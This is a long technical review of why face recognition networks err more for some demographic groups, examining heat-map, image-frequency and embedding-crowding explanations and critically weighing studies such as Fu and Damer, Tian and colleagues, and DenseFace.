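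The large networks show that a large gap in errors between races can exist without a visible difference in the regions a network responds to. ResNet50 and SENet50 responded to a circular area covering nearly the whole face, and their maps were similar for both races. On RFW, however, ResNet50 accepted 90.6% of same-person pairs for white faces and 77.3% for Black faces, and SENet50 had almost the same gap. When Nagpal and colleagues trained these networks further on one race, the response narrowed to the eyes for white faces and to the nose and centre of the face for Black faces. They warn that this could make the networks less general but give no accuracies for the retrained networks, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

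The age experiments are weaker evidence. Children's faces were harder for ResNet50 and SENet50, which accepted under 45% of same-person pairs aged 14 or under, compared with about 81–83% of those aged 15 to 32 and 75–78% of those aged 33 or over. In LightCNN-9 networks each trained on one age group, the maps highlighted hair and face shape for children, the lips, lower face and forehead for young adults, and the eyes for older adults. These results don't establish the own-age bias that Nagpal and colleagues report, because they tested each LightCNN-9 only on the age group it was trained on. Showing that bias would require a network trained on children to recognise children better than a network trained on adults does.

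### Variation between photographs

In *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models*, Fu and Damer (2022) studied networks whose training was not limited to one demographic group. They made Score-CAM maps for the photographs in RFW and BFW with two public ArcFace networks, the 100-layer r100 and the smaller r50. They describe weighting the feature maps according to the layer before the embedding, but do not specify which number they used in place of the class score.

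Their first step was to average the maps of each group. If aᵏ(i, j) is the value at position (i, j) in the map of photograph k, the mean map for a group with N photographs is

ā(i, j) = (1/N) Σₖ aᵏ(i, j)

The mean maps were nearly identical for all four ethnic groups and for both genders, even though the error rates were not. (The heat maps that Serna and colleagues published with their Sensitive Loss, a method for narrowing the gap, did look different by group.) Fu and Damer therefore measured how much the maps vary within a group, using the standard deviation at each position:

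σ(i, j) = √[(1/N) Σₖ (aᵏ(i, j) − ā(i, j))²]

They then compared two groups by taking the absolute difference between their variation maps:

D(i, j) = |σ₁(i, j) − σ₂(i, j)|

Suppose the values at one point on the cheek are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for three faces from one group, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for three faces from another. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, so their mean maps are the same at that point. The standard deviations are 0.245 and 0.082, a difference of 0.163.

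Fu and Damer compared every ethnic group with Caucasian faces, which had the lowest error rates overall, and women with men. The differences in variation were largest in these regions:

| Comparison | Regions with the largest difference |
|---|---|
| Asian and Caucasian | Cheeks and forehead |
| African and Caucasian | Mouth, chin and forehead |
| Indian and Caucasian | Nose and outer corners of the eyes |
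| Women and men | Forehead and chin |

The ethnic patterns were largely the same in both networks and both test sets, so they are unlikely to be a fluke of one test set. The gender pattern was similar in both networks on BFW, the only set with gender labels. But the networks have the same basic design and training loss, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated networks would be.

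It is also unclear how large a difference would arise by chance. A difference map between any two sets of photographs will have a highest region. The paper does not provide a baseline, which could come from comparing two random halves of the Caucasian photographs.

A more basic difficulty is that the variation map mixes two kinds of variation. Maps differ between people, and they also differ between photographs of one person because of pose, expression and lighting. At each position,

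total variance = variance between people's average maps + average variance within each person's maps

Differences between people may help a network tell them apart, while differences between photographs of one person may make that person harder to recognise. Because σ combines both, a high value could occur with few errors or many. BFW has 25 photographs of each person, which is enough to measure the two kinds of difference separately.

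### The maps and the error rates

Fu and Damer publish error rates for the same networks and test sets, so readers can compare them with the maps. This table gives their results for ArcFace r100 at the threshold they label as an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000.

| Group | FMR, BFW | FNMR, BFW | FMR, RFW | FNMR, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 0.04% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Asian | 0.36% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
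| African | 0.18% | 10.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Indian | 0.21% | 10.5% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

On BFW, Asian faces had nine times the false match rate of Caucasian faces and almost three times the false non-match rate. Asian faces also had the largest differences in the variation maps, and Fu and Damer write that these differences are "probably related" to the high error rates.

The results on RFW fit this explanation less well. The maps looked much the same as on BFW, but African faces had the highest false match rate. The difference from Asian faces in the table is small, at about 270 false matches against 240 in 3,000 pairs, but African faces had the highest rate with both networks at all three thresholds in the paper. The explanation fits false non-matches better, since Asian faces had the highest false non-match rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of test set, network and threshold. If the variation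 maps track anything, it is probably false non-matches.

Even this agreement is weak evidence, because the group with the largest map difference would also be the worst of the three non-Caucasian groups a third of the time by chance. Fu and Damer do not rank the other groups by the size of their map differences, so their results don't allow an ordering test.

The RFW figures also have problems. The four false match rates average 6.5%, about 65 times the rate in the threshold's label. Fu and Damer set the threshold on the entire test set, and may have used a broader set of pairs than they used for the group figures. The threshold is so loose that there are only 15 false non-matches for Caucasian faces and 6 for African faces, too few for the order of the groups in the last column to mean much.

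The error gap is much smaller for gender than for ethnicity. At the same threshold on BFW, r100 had false match rates of 0.18% for women and 0.11% for men, and false non-match rates of 11.0% and 10.6%. The forehead and chin still stood out in the maps, so a clear pattern in a difference map doesn't imply a large gap in errors.

The comparison between the two networks also gives the explanation little support. The maps of r50 varied more than those of r100, which Fu and Damer connect with r50's lower accuracy. But r50 was slightly fairer on ethnicity by their fairness index, averaged over thresholds, at 0.953 against 0.949 on RFW and 0.947 against 0.943 on BFW. The index is 1 minus the average of the largest gaps in FMR and FNMR, so it rises when both kinds of error become rare. On RFW with r100, it rose from 0.879 at the loosest threshold to 0.992 at the strictest, while the ratio of the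 highest FMR to the lowest grew from about 3 to 11.

### Agreement with facial measurements

Fu and Damer also argue that their regions agree with studies of real faces. They rely mainly on *Facial Anthropometric Differences among Gender, Ethnicity, and Age Groups* (Zhuang, Landsittel and colleagues, 2010), which used a survey of 3,997 US workers to study respirator fit. Two of the largest differences between African American and Caucasian workers were in tape measurements from ear to ear, which were longer in African American workers by 9.4 mm across the chin and 9.1 mm just under the nose. Fu and Damer's maps for African faces highlight the mouth and chin, and they take this agreement as confirmation that their tools work.

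The paper also says the survey had no information on Asian faces, but the survey included a fourth group, labelled "other", that was mainly Asian. In that group, the chin measurement was 8.5 mm longer than for Caucasian workers and the measurement under the nose was 9.2 mm longer, almost the same as for African Americans. If these measurements predicted where the maps differ, the mouth and chin should stand out for Asian faces too, but the maps highlight the cheeks and forehead instead.

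Other measurements would fit the Asian maps better. Faces in the mainly Asian group were 5.0 mm wider across the cheekbones, and the tape measurement across the forehead was 5.2 mm longer. But with 18 facial dimensions to choose from, a researcher can find support for almost any region. The most striking difference in the survey was in nose breadth. African American workers had noses 7.6 mm broader than the Caucasian baseline of 34.3 mm, a difference of 22%, while the chin measurement differed by only 3%. Yet the African maps don't highlight the nose at all, although the maps for Indian faces do.

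Zhuang and colleagues' measurements show differences between group averages, whereas D compares how much the maps vary within each group. Two groups' chins can differ on average but vary equally within each group. The system also aligns and scales every photograph first, which removes much of the difference in size that a tape measure records.

The evidence on gender is similar. Women's faces were smaller than men's on nearly every measurement, including across the chin (by 16.1 mm) and forehead (by 9.3 mm), the two regions in the gender maps. Fu and Damer also cite a 1993 study in which the chin and brow most affected people's judgements of whether a face was male or female, though judging gender is a different task from recognition.

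Agreement with face measurements could at most be evidence that the maps respond to real differences in face shape and are not only noise. It would not connect the maps to errors. The measurements are also less settled for ethnicity than for gender. *The influence of gender and ethnicity on facemasks and respiratory protective equipment*, a review of face-measurement studies, confirmed that women's faces are smaller on 14 measurements but could not establish differences by race, and noted that minority groups remain under-represented in the studies.

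### Pairs of photographs and image frequencies

Newer tools explain the similarity score of a pair of photographs, so they don't need a class score. They can help show why the network matched the two, which a map of one photograph cannot. In *Recognition Performance Variation Across Demographic Groups*, Huber, Luu and Damer (2024) applied two of these tools to five networks with different patterns of bias. On the worst-served group, the more biased networks responded to regions spread over the face, while the less biased ones responded mostly to the main facial features.

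This is hard to reconcile with Nagpal and colleagues' suggestion that using almost the whole face might make a network more general. The two studies used different tools on different networks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But researchers can't treat a wide response as a sign of either fairness or bias until they know which tool measures it correctly.

Huber and colleagues studied image frequencies rather than regions of the face. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are broad changes between light and dark, such as the shading of a cheek, and high frequencies are fine details such as eyelashes and skin texture. A network may use patterns too faint for people to notice, and a heat map of regions can't show which frequencies matter within a region.

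They used a method that Huber and Damer, in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, had introduced. It converts both photographs of a pair into frequencies, deletes one narrow band, and converts them back into images. The importance of band b is the resulting change in the pair's similarity score s:

h_b = |s − s_b|

The method then scales the values for each pair so that they add up to 1, which makes pairs comparable.

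Huber and colleagues trained one network on an ethnically balanced set of 1.2 million photographs of 28,000 people, and four more on versions of the set that each left out one ethnic group. They tested these five networks on RFW, along with two public networks trained on an ethnically unbalanced set.

| Group | Accuracy, balanced training | Accuracy when training left this group out |
|---|---|---|
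| African | 92.9% | 80.3% |
| Asian | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| Caucasian | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Indian | 94.0% | 90.2% |

Low frequencies mattered most in all groups, but by different amounts. In six of the seven networks, low frequencies were more important for African faces than for other faces, and high frequencies were less important. Asian faces mostly showed the opposite pattern. In the seventh network, a public one called AdaFace, high frequencies were more important for African faces than for others.

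Low frequencies became even more important for African, Caucasian and Indian faces in networks trained without that group. For Asian faces, the lowest band became less important and a slightly higher one more important. These shifts are the best evidence in the study, because every network was tested on the same photographs, so the photographs can't explain the change. The shifts suggest that networks depend more on broad shading when a type of face is unfamiliar. As with the activation gap, though, the shifts and the lower accuracy could be separate effects of the training data.

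Frequency importance also doesn't match the order of accuracy across groups. With balanced training, accuracy was lowest on African and Asian faces, which are at opposite ends of the frequency pattern. Heavy use of low frequencies therefore can't explain the errors on both.

The photographs may account for some of the difference between groups within a single network. A blurred photograph contains little fine detail, so deleting the high frequencies barely alters it, and strong shadows put more of the image into the low frequencies. Huber and colleagues didn't match the groups for sharpness or lighting. They acknowledge that the networks never saw images with missing frequencies in training and may react to them in unusual ways. They leave open whether making frequency importance more equal would also reduce the bias.

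### How far to trust heat maps

All the studies of facial regions assume that a heat map reflects what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that this is not always true. They proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. A heat map that depends on what the network learned should change greatly in both tests.

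Grad-CAM passed a test that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones to see whether the heat map changes. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had lost their learned weights, although the map's underlying values had changed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps can't be judged by eye alone.

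Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM passes the first test. This is reassuring for Fu and Damer's method, but the test used an object classifier. Passing also shows only that the map depends on the weights, so the map could still highlight the wrong region.

Defenders of the methods that failed question the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. The paper concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer ordinary backpropagation to the guided version, and notes that the correct map is generally unknown. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from methods that leave gradients unmodified do change when the network's weights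 are randomized. It suggests that this may be partly because random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a map could change even if it was not a good explanation to begin with.

Aligned portraits have the eyes, nose and mouth in nearly the same places, so even a network with random weights might produce maps that follow those features. Fu and Damer could test this by repeating their procedure with random weights. If the cheeks and forehead still stood out for Asian faces, the pattern would come from the photographs or the network's design, not from anything the network had learned.

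Heat maps may also be more accurate for some groups than for others. In *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested Grad-CAM and a variant on networks that detect attempts to fool a camera with a printed photograph or a mask. They started from a black image, added the map's highest-ranked pixels, and measured how quickly the network's errors fell. The errors fell faster for men than for women, even in a network trained only on women. In the reverse test, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels, the maps were better for women in two of the three networks. The differences were small and the task was not face recognition, but the results show that a difference between two groups' maps can come from the mapping tool.

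Maps for face recognition can be tested more directly, using images where the right answer is known. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) altered one feature of a face, such as the nose, eyebrows or mouth, so that the picture would count as a different person. A good map of why the original matches and the altered version doesn't should highlight that feature. Their benchmark has 3,648 such cases from 95 people, and they used it to compare five mapping methods on three recognition systems. A larger version with enough people from each demographic group could show whether a method finds the right feature equally often for every group, which researchers assume when they compare maps between groups.

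## How closely each group's faces are packed in the embedding space

A face recognition system's decision depends only on the embeddings, whereas activation strength and activation maps describe earlier steps in computing them. If a network places the people of one group close together in face space, it will mistake them for one another more often. Psychologists proposed this explanation for human errors long before deep networks existed, and researchers who study networks have borrowed much of it.

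### Valentine's face space

People tend to recognize faces of their own race better than faces of other races, which is called the other-race effect. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) defines it as an interaction between the race of the viewer and the race of the face. A test of the effect needs viewers from both groups, because one set of faces may be harder for everyone.

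In 1991 the psychologist Tim Valentine explained the effect by proposing that people, too, represent faces in a face space. The theory doesn't specify the dimensions, which might be the width of the face, the distance between the eyes or something more general such as age. Typical faces lie close together near the centre, while distinctive faces lie further out with few neighbours. A glimpse of a face gives a viewer only a rough idea of its position, so the viewer is more likely to confuse faces that lie close together.

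The explanation of the other-race effect assumes that experience selects and scales the dimensions to separate the faces a person has to tell apart (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014, *Face-space*). Faces from an unfamiliar group differ from each other in ways that these dimensions capture poorly, so they form a dense cluster. *Those Virtual People all Look the Same to me* describes the resulting errors, which are the human counterpart of false matches. A new face from the dense cluster resembles many remembered ones, so people more often believe they have seen it before.

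Exposure alone does not seem to be enough for people to learn to recognise another group's faces. Valentine and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which people learned to do so only if their social surroundings required them to tell the group's members apart. Those who learned then became slightly worse at recognising their own group. The account explains some other biases less well. For example, people recognise students of their own university better than students of another, although the two sets of faces do not differ physically.

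Drawings of face space can also mislead, because they show two dimensions and the theory assumes many more. Many faces lie near the centre in two dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions nearly all lie about the same distance from it, roughly 32 standard deviations (the square root of 1,000). The centre is still the densest place, but it is hard to judge its density from a drawing. Two-dimensional plots of embeddings are also a poor guide to density. Many papers make them with t-SNE, which adjusts its distance scale around each point and so tends to even out real differences in density.

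### From crowding to false matches

The average similarity score between different people in the same group directly measures how closely a network packs that group's faces. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the average is 0.05 in one group and 0.10 in another.

| Average score for different people | FMR at threshold 0.30 | FMR at threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
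| 0.05 | 1 in 5,630 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 470 | 1 in 5,630 |

At a threshold of 0.30, which is 3.57 standard deviations above the first group's average and 2.86 above the second's, the second group has about twelve times as many false matches as the first. As in the earlier example, the ratio grows with the threshold, reaching nearly 20 at 0.35. A difference in crowding that would be hard to see in a plot can therefore produce a large gap in errors.

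The average score also has a geometric meaning. If every embedding has length 1, and **m** is the average of a large group's embeddings, then

average score between different people ≈ ‖**m**‖²

An average score of 0.05 means that **m** has a length of 0.22, and a score of 0.10 means a length of 0.32. This vector is longer when the group's faces share more of a common direction. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) uses the average cosine distance of a group's faces from their mean to measure this, which is 1 − ‖**m**‖ for embeddings of length 1. The distance falls from 0.78 to 0.68 when the average score rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

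Crowding is thus much more directly related to the errors than activation strength is. The average score and the FMR describe the centre and the tail of the same set of scores, so a correlation between them is not very surprising. They can still diverge, because the tail also depends on the spread. If the average stays at 0.05 and the standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 0.08, the FMR at a threshold of 0.30 grows fivefold with no change in average crowding. Even a perfect correlation would not explain why the network packs one group more tightly than another.

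Crowding also changes how strong a score is as evidence. Forensic laboratories convert each score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the photographs show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested the same conversion for all groups on simulated surveillance video of synthetic faces. It overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces and understated it for Northern European faces, and the two groups differed by a factor of more than five.

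### Spacing between people and the spread of one person's photographs

False non-matches depend instead on how widely the embeddings of one person's photographs scatter. A group can be crowded and still have tight clusters for each person, or the reverse. One common measure, d′ (d-prime), combines the two:

d′ = (average same-person score − average different-person score) / √[(σ²_same + σ²_different) / 2]

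where σ is the standard deviation of each set of scores. A low d′ does not show which set is responsible.

Women seem to have both a higher false match rate (FMR) and a higher false non-match rate (FNMR) than men. The 2020 study described earlier found this, and *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) finds it again with ArcFace among Caucasian, African American and Asian faces. Crowding can explain women's higher FMR but not their higher FNMR.

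For the *FairFace Challenge*, a public competition, organisers collected about 153,000 photographs of 6,139 people, labelled them by gender and skin colour, and invited teams to submit systems that were both accurate and fair. Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2020), in *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020*, analysed the ten best. These systems gave higher similarity scores to pairs of faces from some groups, which made them less accurate for those groups when the photographs showed different people and more accurate when they showed the same person.

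Dark-skinned women were the clearest case. Sixta and colleagues split the test pairs by age, pose, glasses and other attributes, and recorded which group did worst in each combination. On different-person pairs, dark-skinned women did worst in 45.5% of combinations and light-skinned men in 12.6%. On same-person pairs, the figures were 11.2% for dark-skinned women and 42.2% for light-skinned men. The differences in accuracy were at most a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the winning team's system did not follow the pattern. Since the analysis used only scores, it cannot show what in the embeddings raised the scores. A shared component in one group's embeddings, like the fixed offset in the earlier calculation about weak activations, would raise scores on both kinds of pair.

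The spread of one person's photographs seems to depend more on the photographs than on the person's demographic group. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) examined people outside the training data on a range of test sets. Pose and image quality changed the shape of each person's cluster most, and demographic make-up changed it less. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) measured both the spread of each person's photographs and how closely different people are packed in the same network. Photographs of one person were about equally concentrated in all four racial groups, but different people were packed more densely around non-Caucasian faces than Caucasian ones, and around women's faces than men's. This fits the NIST results, in which false matches differ much more between groups than false non-matches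 do.

### How well crowding tracks false matches

Several studies find that groups whose faces are packed more closely also have more false matches. In *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023), African, Asian and Indian faces all had higher within-group similarity and more false positives than Caucasian faces. This comparison shows only that the least closely packed group also had the fewest false positives.

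*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) offers a better test because it compares two networks. It starts with one embedding per person and repeatedly merges the nearest ones into clusters. With ArcFace, women's embeddings began to merge at shorter distances than men's in every data set, most clearly among African Americans in MORPH, where the FMR gap was larger. With a second network, trained on equal numbers of women and men, women had a slightly lower FMR, and men's embeddings began to merge at slightly shorter distances. The crowding must therefore depend at least partly on the network, because a fixed property of the photographs could not produce this reversal.

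Crowding within groups is different from separation between them. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) found that clustering by race and gender accounted for an average of 10% of the variation in scores from five commercial face algorithms, but under 2% for an iris recognition algorithm. This separation helps to explain why most false matches occur between people of the same group, but it does not show which group will have the most false matches, because two well-separated groups can be packed to different degrees.

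The newest measurements come from Geradts, who generated photographs of 4,991 synthetic people in 18 ancestry groups and used eight recognition systems to compare the faces. Groups whose faces were more similar to one another tended to have a higher false match rate (FMR), with a correlation of 0.71. But part of the similarity came from the image generator. One generator made West African faces so alike that Geradts discarded 70% of them as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of Northern European faces. Switching to a second generator roughly halved the measured bias in the likelihood ratios.

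The direction was the same in real photographs, where white faces had 0.17 times the average FMR on BFW and 0.13 times on RFW, averaged over six open networks. The order of the other groups changed between the two test sets. Black faces had 0.72 times the average FMR on BFW, below Asian and Indian faces, and 1.63 times on RFW, above both. A ranking of groups by crowding may therefore differ from one test set to another. Image quality explained little of the difference between groups. In a statistical model of the synthetic faces' different-person scores, correcting for quality, age, gender and features such as glasses reduced the effect of ancestry only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations.

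### Crowding and retraining in VGG-Face

*Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2021) is the study that applies Valentine's theory most directly to a network. It used VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained to name 2,622 people. Photographs of 2,271 of them could still be downloaded. Of those people, 1,984 were white (87.2% by the paper's figures), 211 were Black and 52 were Asian.

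For the test, Tian and colleagues chose 300 people who were not in the network's training data, 100 from each of these three groups. They replaced the network's last layer with a new one with one output per person, and trained only that layer, using 100 photographs of each person. They then tested the network on 50 other photographs of each person. It identified the right person 77.6% of the time, compared with 0.33% for random guessing, and was most accurate on white faces.

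They measured crowding in the second-to-last layer in two ways. The first, in-group similarity, is the average correlation between one person's activations and those of everyone else of the same race. The second is the Euclidean distance from a person's activations to the average of all faces. White faces had the lowest in-group similarity and lay furthest from the average, Black faces had the highest similarity and lay closest, and Asian faces were in between.

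Across individual faces, the share of photographs the network named correctly had a correlation of −0.458 with in-group similarity and 0.579 with distance from the average. The network tended to name distinctive faces correctly more often, as in Valentine's theory. When squared, the correlations correspond to about 21% and 34% of the variation in accuracy, respectively.

In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues trained the same design again on three sets of over 100,000 photographs each. The first set showed 304 white people, the second 304 Asian people, and the third 152 of each. They then tested the networks on 100 other people from each group. They repeated the experiment with three training losses, including ArcFace, to check that the result did not depend on the loss. The table gives each accuracy gap as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages in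 standard deviations.

| Training set | Better-recognised group | Ordinary loss | Focal loss | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White only | White | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Asian only | Asian | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Equal numbers | No significant difference | 0.16 | 0.13 | not given |

The reversal is strong evidence that the training data affected the gap, because the test was the same each time. If the test photographs had just been harder for one group, the same group would have had the advantage throughout. The result for training on equal numbers is weaker evidence, because with 100 people per group, an effect size of 0.16 is compatible with a true gap of more than 0.4, as large as the Asian advantage after training on Asian faces alone. Other experiments on the mix of training faces have given less consistent results. Gwilliam and colleagues, for instance, found less bias after training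 only on African faces than after balanced training.

### Does crowding explain the VGG-Face gap?

Tian and colleagues conclude that unequal data cause the bias by making the network pack less familiar faces closer together, which makes them harder to identify. Both steps have some support, but the group results fit this explanation badly. The next table compares the groups in pairs, again with effect sizes.

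| Comparison | Less crowded, by similarity | Further from the average | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Asian | White, by 1.29 | White, by 0.39 | White, by 0.55 |
| White and Black | White, by 2.08 | White, by 1.29 | White, by 0.35 (p = 0.071) |
| Asian and Black | Asian, by 0.40 | Asian, by 0.77 | No significant difference (p = 0.176) |

Black faces were the most crowded on both measures, so the theory predicts that the network should identify them worst. But it identified them no worse than Asian faces, and the effect sizes suggest it did slightly better. Crowding therefore doesn't predict the full order of accuracy here, though it does correctly predict that the network identifies white faces best.

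The sizes of the accuracy gaps don't fit either. If distance from the average were related to accuracy in the same way between groups as across individual faces, the accuracy gap would roughly equal the distance gap multiplied by the correlation of 0.579. For white and Asian faces this gives 0.22, less than half the measured 0.55. For white and Black faces it gives 0.74, about twice the measured 0.35. Something other than distance must be lowering accuracy on Asian faces, raising it on Black faces, or both. One possible cause is that VGG-Face was trained on four times as many Black people as Asian people.

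The correlations cannot show whether crowding explains the accuracy gap between groups, because they were calculated across 300 individual faces. They would appear even if all three groups had the same average crowding, since distinctive people within each group would still be easier to identify. A better test would check whether the accuracy gap disappears between equally crowded white and Asian faces.

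Retraining does not supply the missing evidence because, as with the activation gap, it changed much more than this one measure. The paper's crowding figures come from the original VGG-Face, so it is unknown whether the Asian-only network spread Asian faces out and packed white faces together. An older and much simpler simulation suggests that it might have. *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception* (Shoura, Liang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Caldara and Abdi trained a network in 2006 to reproduce either white or Asian faces, and in both cases the race left out of training was more densely packed.

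Two features of the method also weaken the link to face recognition errors. First, Euclidean distance from the average grows when activations are stronger overall, so it partly measures activation strength, which cosine similarity ignores. Second, the task was to name one of 300 people using a layer trained on those same people, and such a layer can give more weight to the dimensions that separate a crowded group. A verification system cannot make this adjustment because it uses a fixed formula to compare people it was not trained on, so crowding may matter more there than in this experiment.

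Experiments on people can vary both the race of the viewer and the race of the face. Shoura and colleagues did this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They showed 20 East Asian and 20 white adults the same 60 photographs, half of East Asian men and half of white men. For each pair of photographs, they trained a classifier to identify from the EEG signal which one the person was viewing, and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two faces. Own-race faces were 2.78% farther apart than other-race faces for East Asian participants and 1.44% farther apart for white participants. Because both groups saw the same photographs, the photographs cannot explain the reversal. People with a larger other-race effect in a memory test also tended to have a larger gap between own-race and other-race distances (a correlation of 0.68,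 or 0.41 after controlling for the participant's race). The gaps are small, though, and were significant in the first of two sessions but not in the second. The study supports Valentine's account of people, but it is not evidence that networks err for the same reason.

### Correcting scores for local density

If crowding is behind the false match gap, a system could compensate by demanding a higher similarity in crowded parts of face space. DenseFace does this for networks that are already trained, without changing the embeddings. It describes the surroundings of each face with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

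p(**z**) = C_d(κ) · exp(κ **μ** · **z**)

Here **z** is any direction, **μ** is the centre of the distribution, and d is the number of dimensions, usually 512. The density κ measures how tightly the distribution concentrates around its centre. All directions are equally likely when κ = 0. C_d(κ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To estimate κ, Bultygov and colleagues built a reference set of 54,000 people, with equal numbers from each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and gave each person one averaged embedding. For a new face, the method finds the K = 128 nearest reference people and calculates the length r of their average embedding. The closer the neighbours are to each other, the longer the average. The density is then

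κ = r(d − r²) / (1 − r²)

In practice the neighbours are almost at right angles to each other, so their average is short. The method therefore subtracts a margin of 60 degrees from every angle between neighbours before calculating r, so a pair 80 degrees apart counts as 20 degrees apart. If all the neighbours were at right angles, the subtraction would raise κ from about 46 to about 3,600.

The corrected score for two faces with embeddings **z**₁ and **z**₂ measures how likely it is that their two distributions describe the same person:

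S = log C_d(κ₁) + log C_d(κ₂) − log C_d(‖κ₁**z**₁ + κ₂**z**₂‖)

Two faces with densities of 4,000 and a cosine similarity of 0.30 get about the same corrected score as two faces with densities of 4,400 and a similarity of 0.35. A 10% increase in density thus raises the similarity needed for the same score by 0.05, which was the difference between the two groups in the FMR table above. This effect depends on the large values of κ. When κ is small compared with d, the formula is close to a constant plus κ₁κ₂/d times the cosine similarity, so higher density would raise a positive score instead of lowering it.

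Bultygov and colleagues set one threshold for each network, at which Caucasian faces have an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and compared the other groups' FMRs with that rate. On RFW they used all possible pairs, which gave about 50 million different-person pairs per group instead of the usual 3,000. The second test set, RB-WebFace, also has four racial groups. Each cell in the table gives the figure for cosine similarity and then for DenseFace, where 1 means the same FMR as for Caucasian faces.

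| Network, training data and test set | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace R50, Glint360K, on RFW | 8.8 → 0.9 | 7.7 → 0.4 | 6.0 → 0.6 |
| AdaFace R50, WebFace4M, on RFW | 7.7 → 1.1 | 5.8 → 0.6 | 5.6 → 0.7 |
| AdaFace R100, WebFace12M, on RFW | 6.7 → 1.7 | 4.8 → 1.2 | 5.4 → 1.4 |
| CosFace R50, Glint360K, on RB-WebFace | 3.7 → 0.4 | 10.0 → 0.7 | 5.2 → 0.9 |
| AdaFace R100, MS1MV2, on RB-WebFace | 2.9 → 1.4 | 5.3 → 3.1 | 4.7 → 1.8 |

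The gaps shrink in every row, often to a fraction of their original size, but the method sometimes overshoots. With CosFace on RFW, for example, Caucasian faces have more than twice as many false matches as Asian faces.

The size of the correction depends on two settings, the number of neighbours and the margin. For AdaFace R50 on RFW, using 10 neighbours instead of 128 cuts the African figure from 1.1 to 0.03, and using 1,024 raises it to 4.5. A margin of 45 degrees gives 3.0, and 75 degrees gives 0.3. Bultygov and colleagues compared these settings on RFW, which also supplies most of their headline results, so the near-equality there partly reflects tuning. The last row of the table, where Asian faces still have three times the Caucasian rate, may be closer to what a new user could expect.

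Overall accuracy did not fall. On a test that mixed all the RFW photographs, with one threshold set to a false match rate of 1 in a million, AdaFace R100 trained on WebFace12M accepted 94.7% of same-person pairs with cosine similarity and 95.3% with DenseFace. The results for separate groups are less informative because each group has its own threshold. A correction that lowers scores in crowded regions also lowers same-person scores there, which could give the crowded groups more false non-matches at a shared threshold, but the paper has no figures for this.

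The usual RFW accuracy figures hide crowding because they use a separate threshold for each group, which cancels an overall shift in that group's scores, as in the earlier worked example. CosFace R50 looks fairer than AdaFace R50 on these figures, with a standard deviation in accuracy between groups of 0.53 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for AdaFace R50. At one shared threshold, however, CosFace R50 has larger false match gaps than AdaFace R50 for all three groups.

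DenseFace comes closer to an intervention than anything in Tian and colleagues' study, but it changes only the rule for comparing faces, not how crowded they are. A rule based on any quantity that differs between groups could narrow the gap, even if that quantity had nothing to do with the cause. Density might work only as a stand-in for race, because a face's nearest neighbours come more often from its own group than from any other single group. The largest improvement came from balancing the reference set by race and gender, which is consistent with density being either a cause of the gap or a stand-in for race.

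Testing within groups can help show whether density itself matters or is only a stand-in for race, since a stand-in for race would not predict which faces inside one group cause false matches. When Bultygov and colleagues removed the photographs with the highest density, the false match rate (FMR) fell for African and Indian faces but changed less for Caucasian and Asian faces. Density therefore carries information about individual faces in at least two of the groups.

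Equal training data did not remove the crowding either. In a CosFace network trained on BUPT-Balancedface, which has the same number of people from each of the four groups, the FMR was 6.2 times as high for African faces as for Caucasian faces, and 4.0 times as high for Indian faces. DenseFace reduced these ratios to 1.4 and 1.0. The ratio for Asian faces was only 1.7 before correction, so these findings do not contradict Tian and colleagues, who tried equal numbers only with white and Asian faces, but they show that the earlier result does not extend to every group.

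Geradts tested a simpler correction based on the same idea. Without using demographic labels, it compares each photograph with 600 reference faces of mixed origin, takes the 100 highest scores, and expresses each new score for that photograph relative to the average and standard deviation of those 100. A photograph in a crowded region has high reference scores, so it needs a higher raw score to count as a match. On real photographs degraded to surveillance-camera quality, the correction reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest group FMR from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3.

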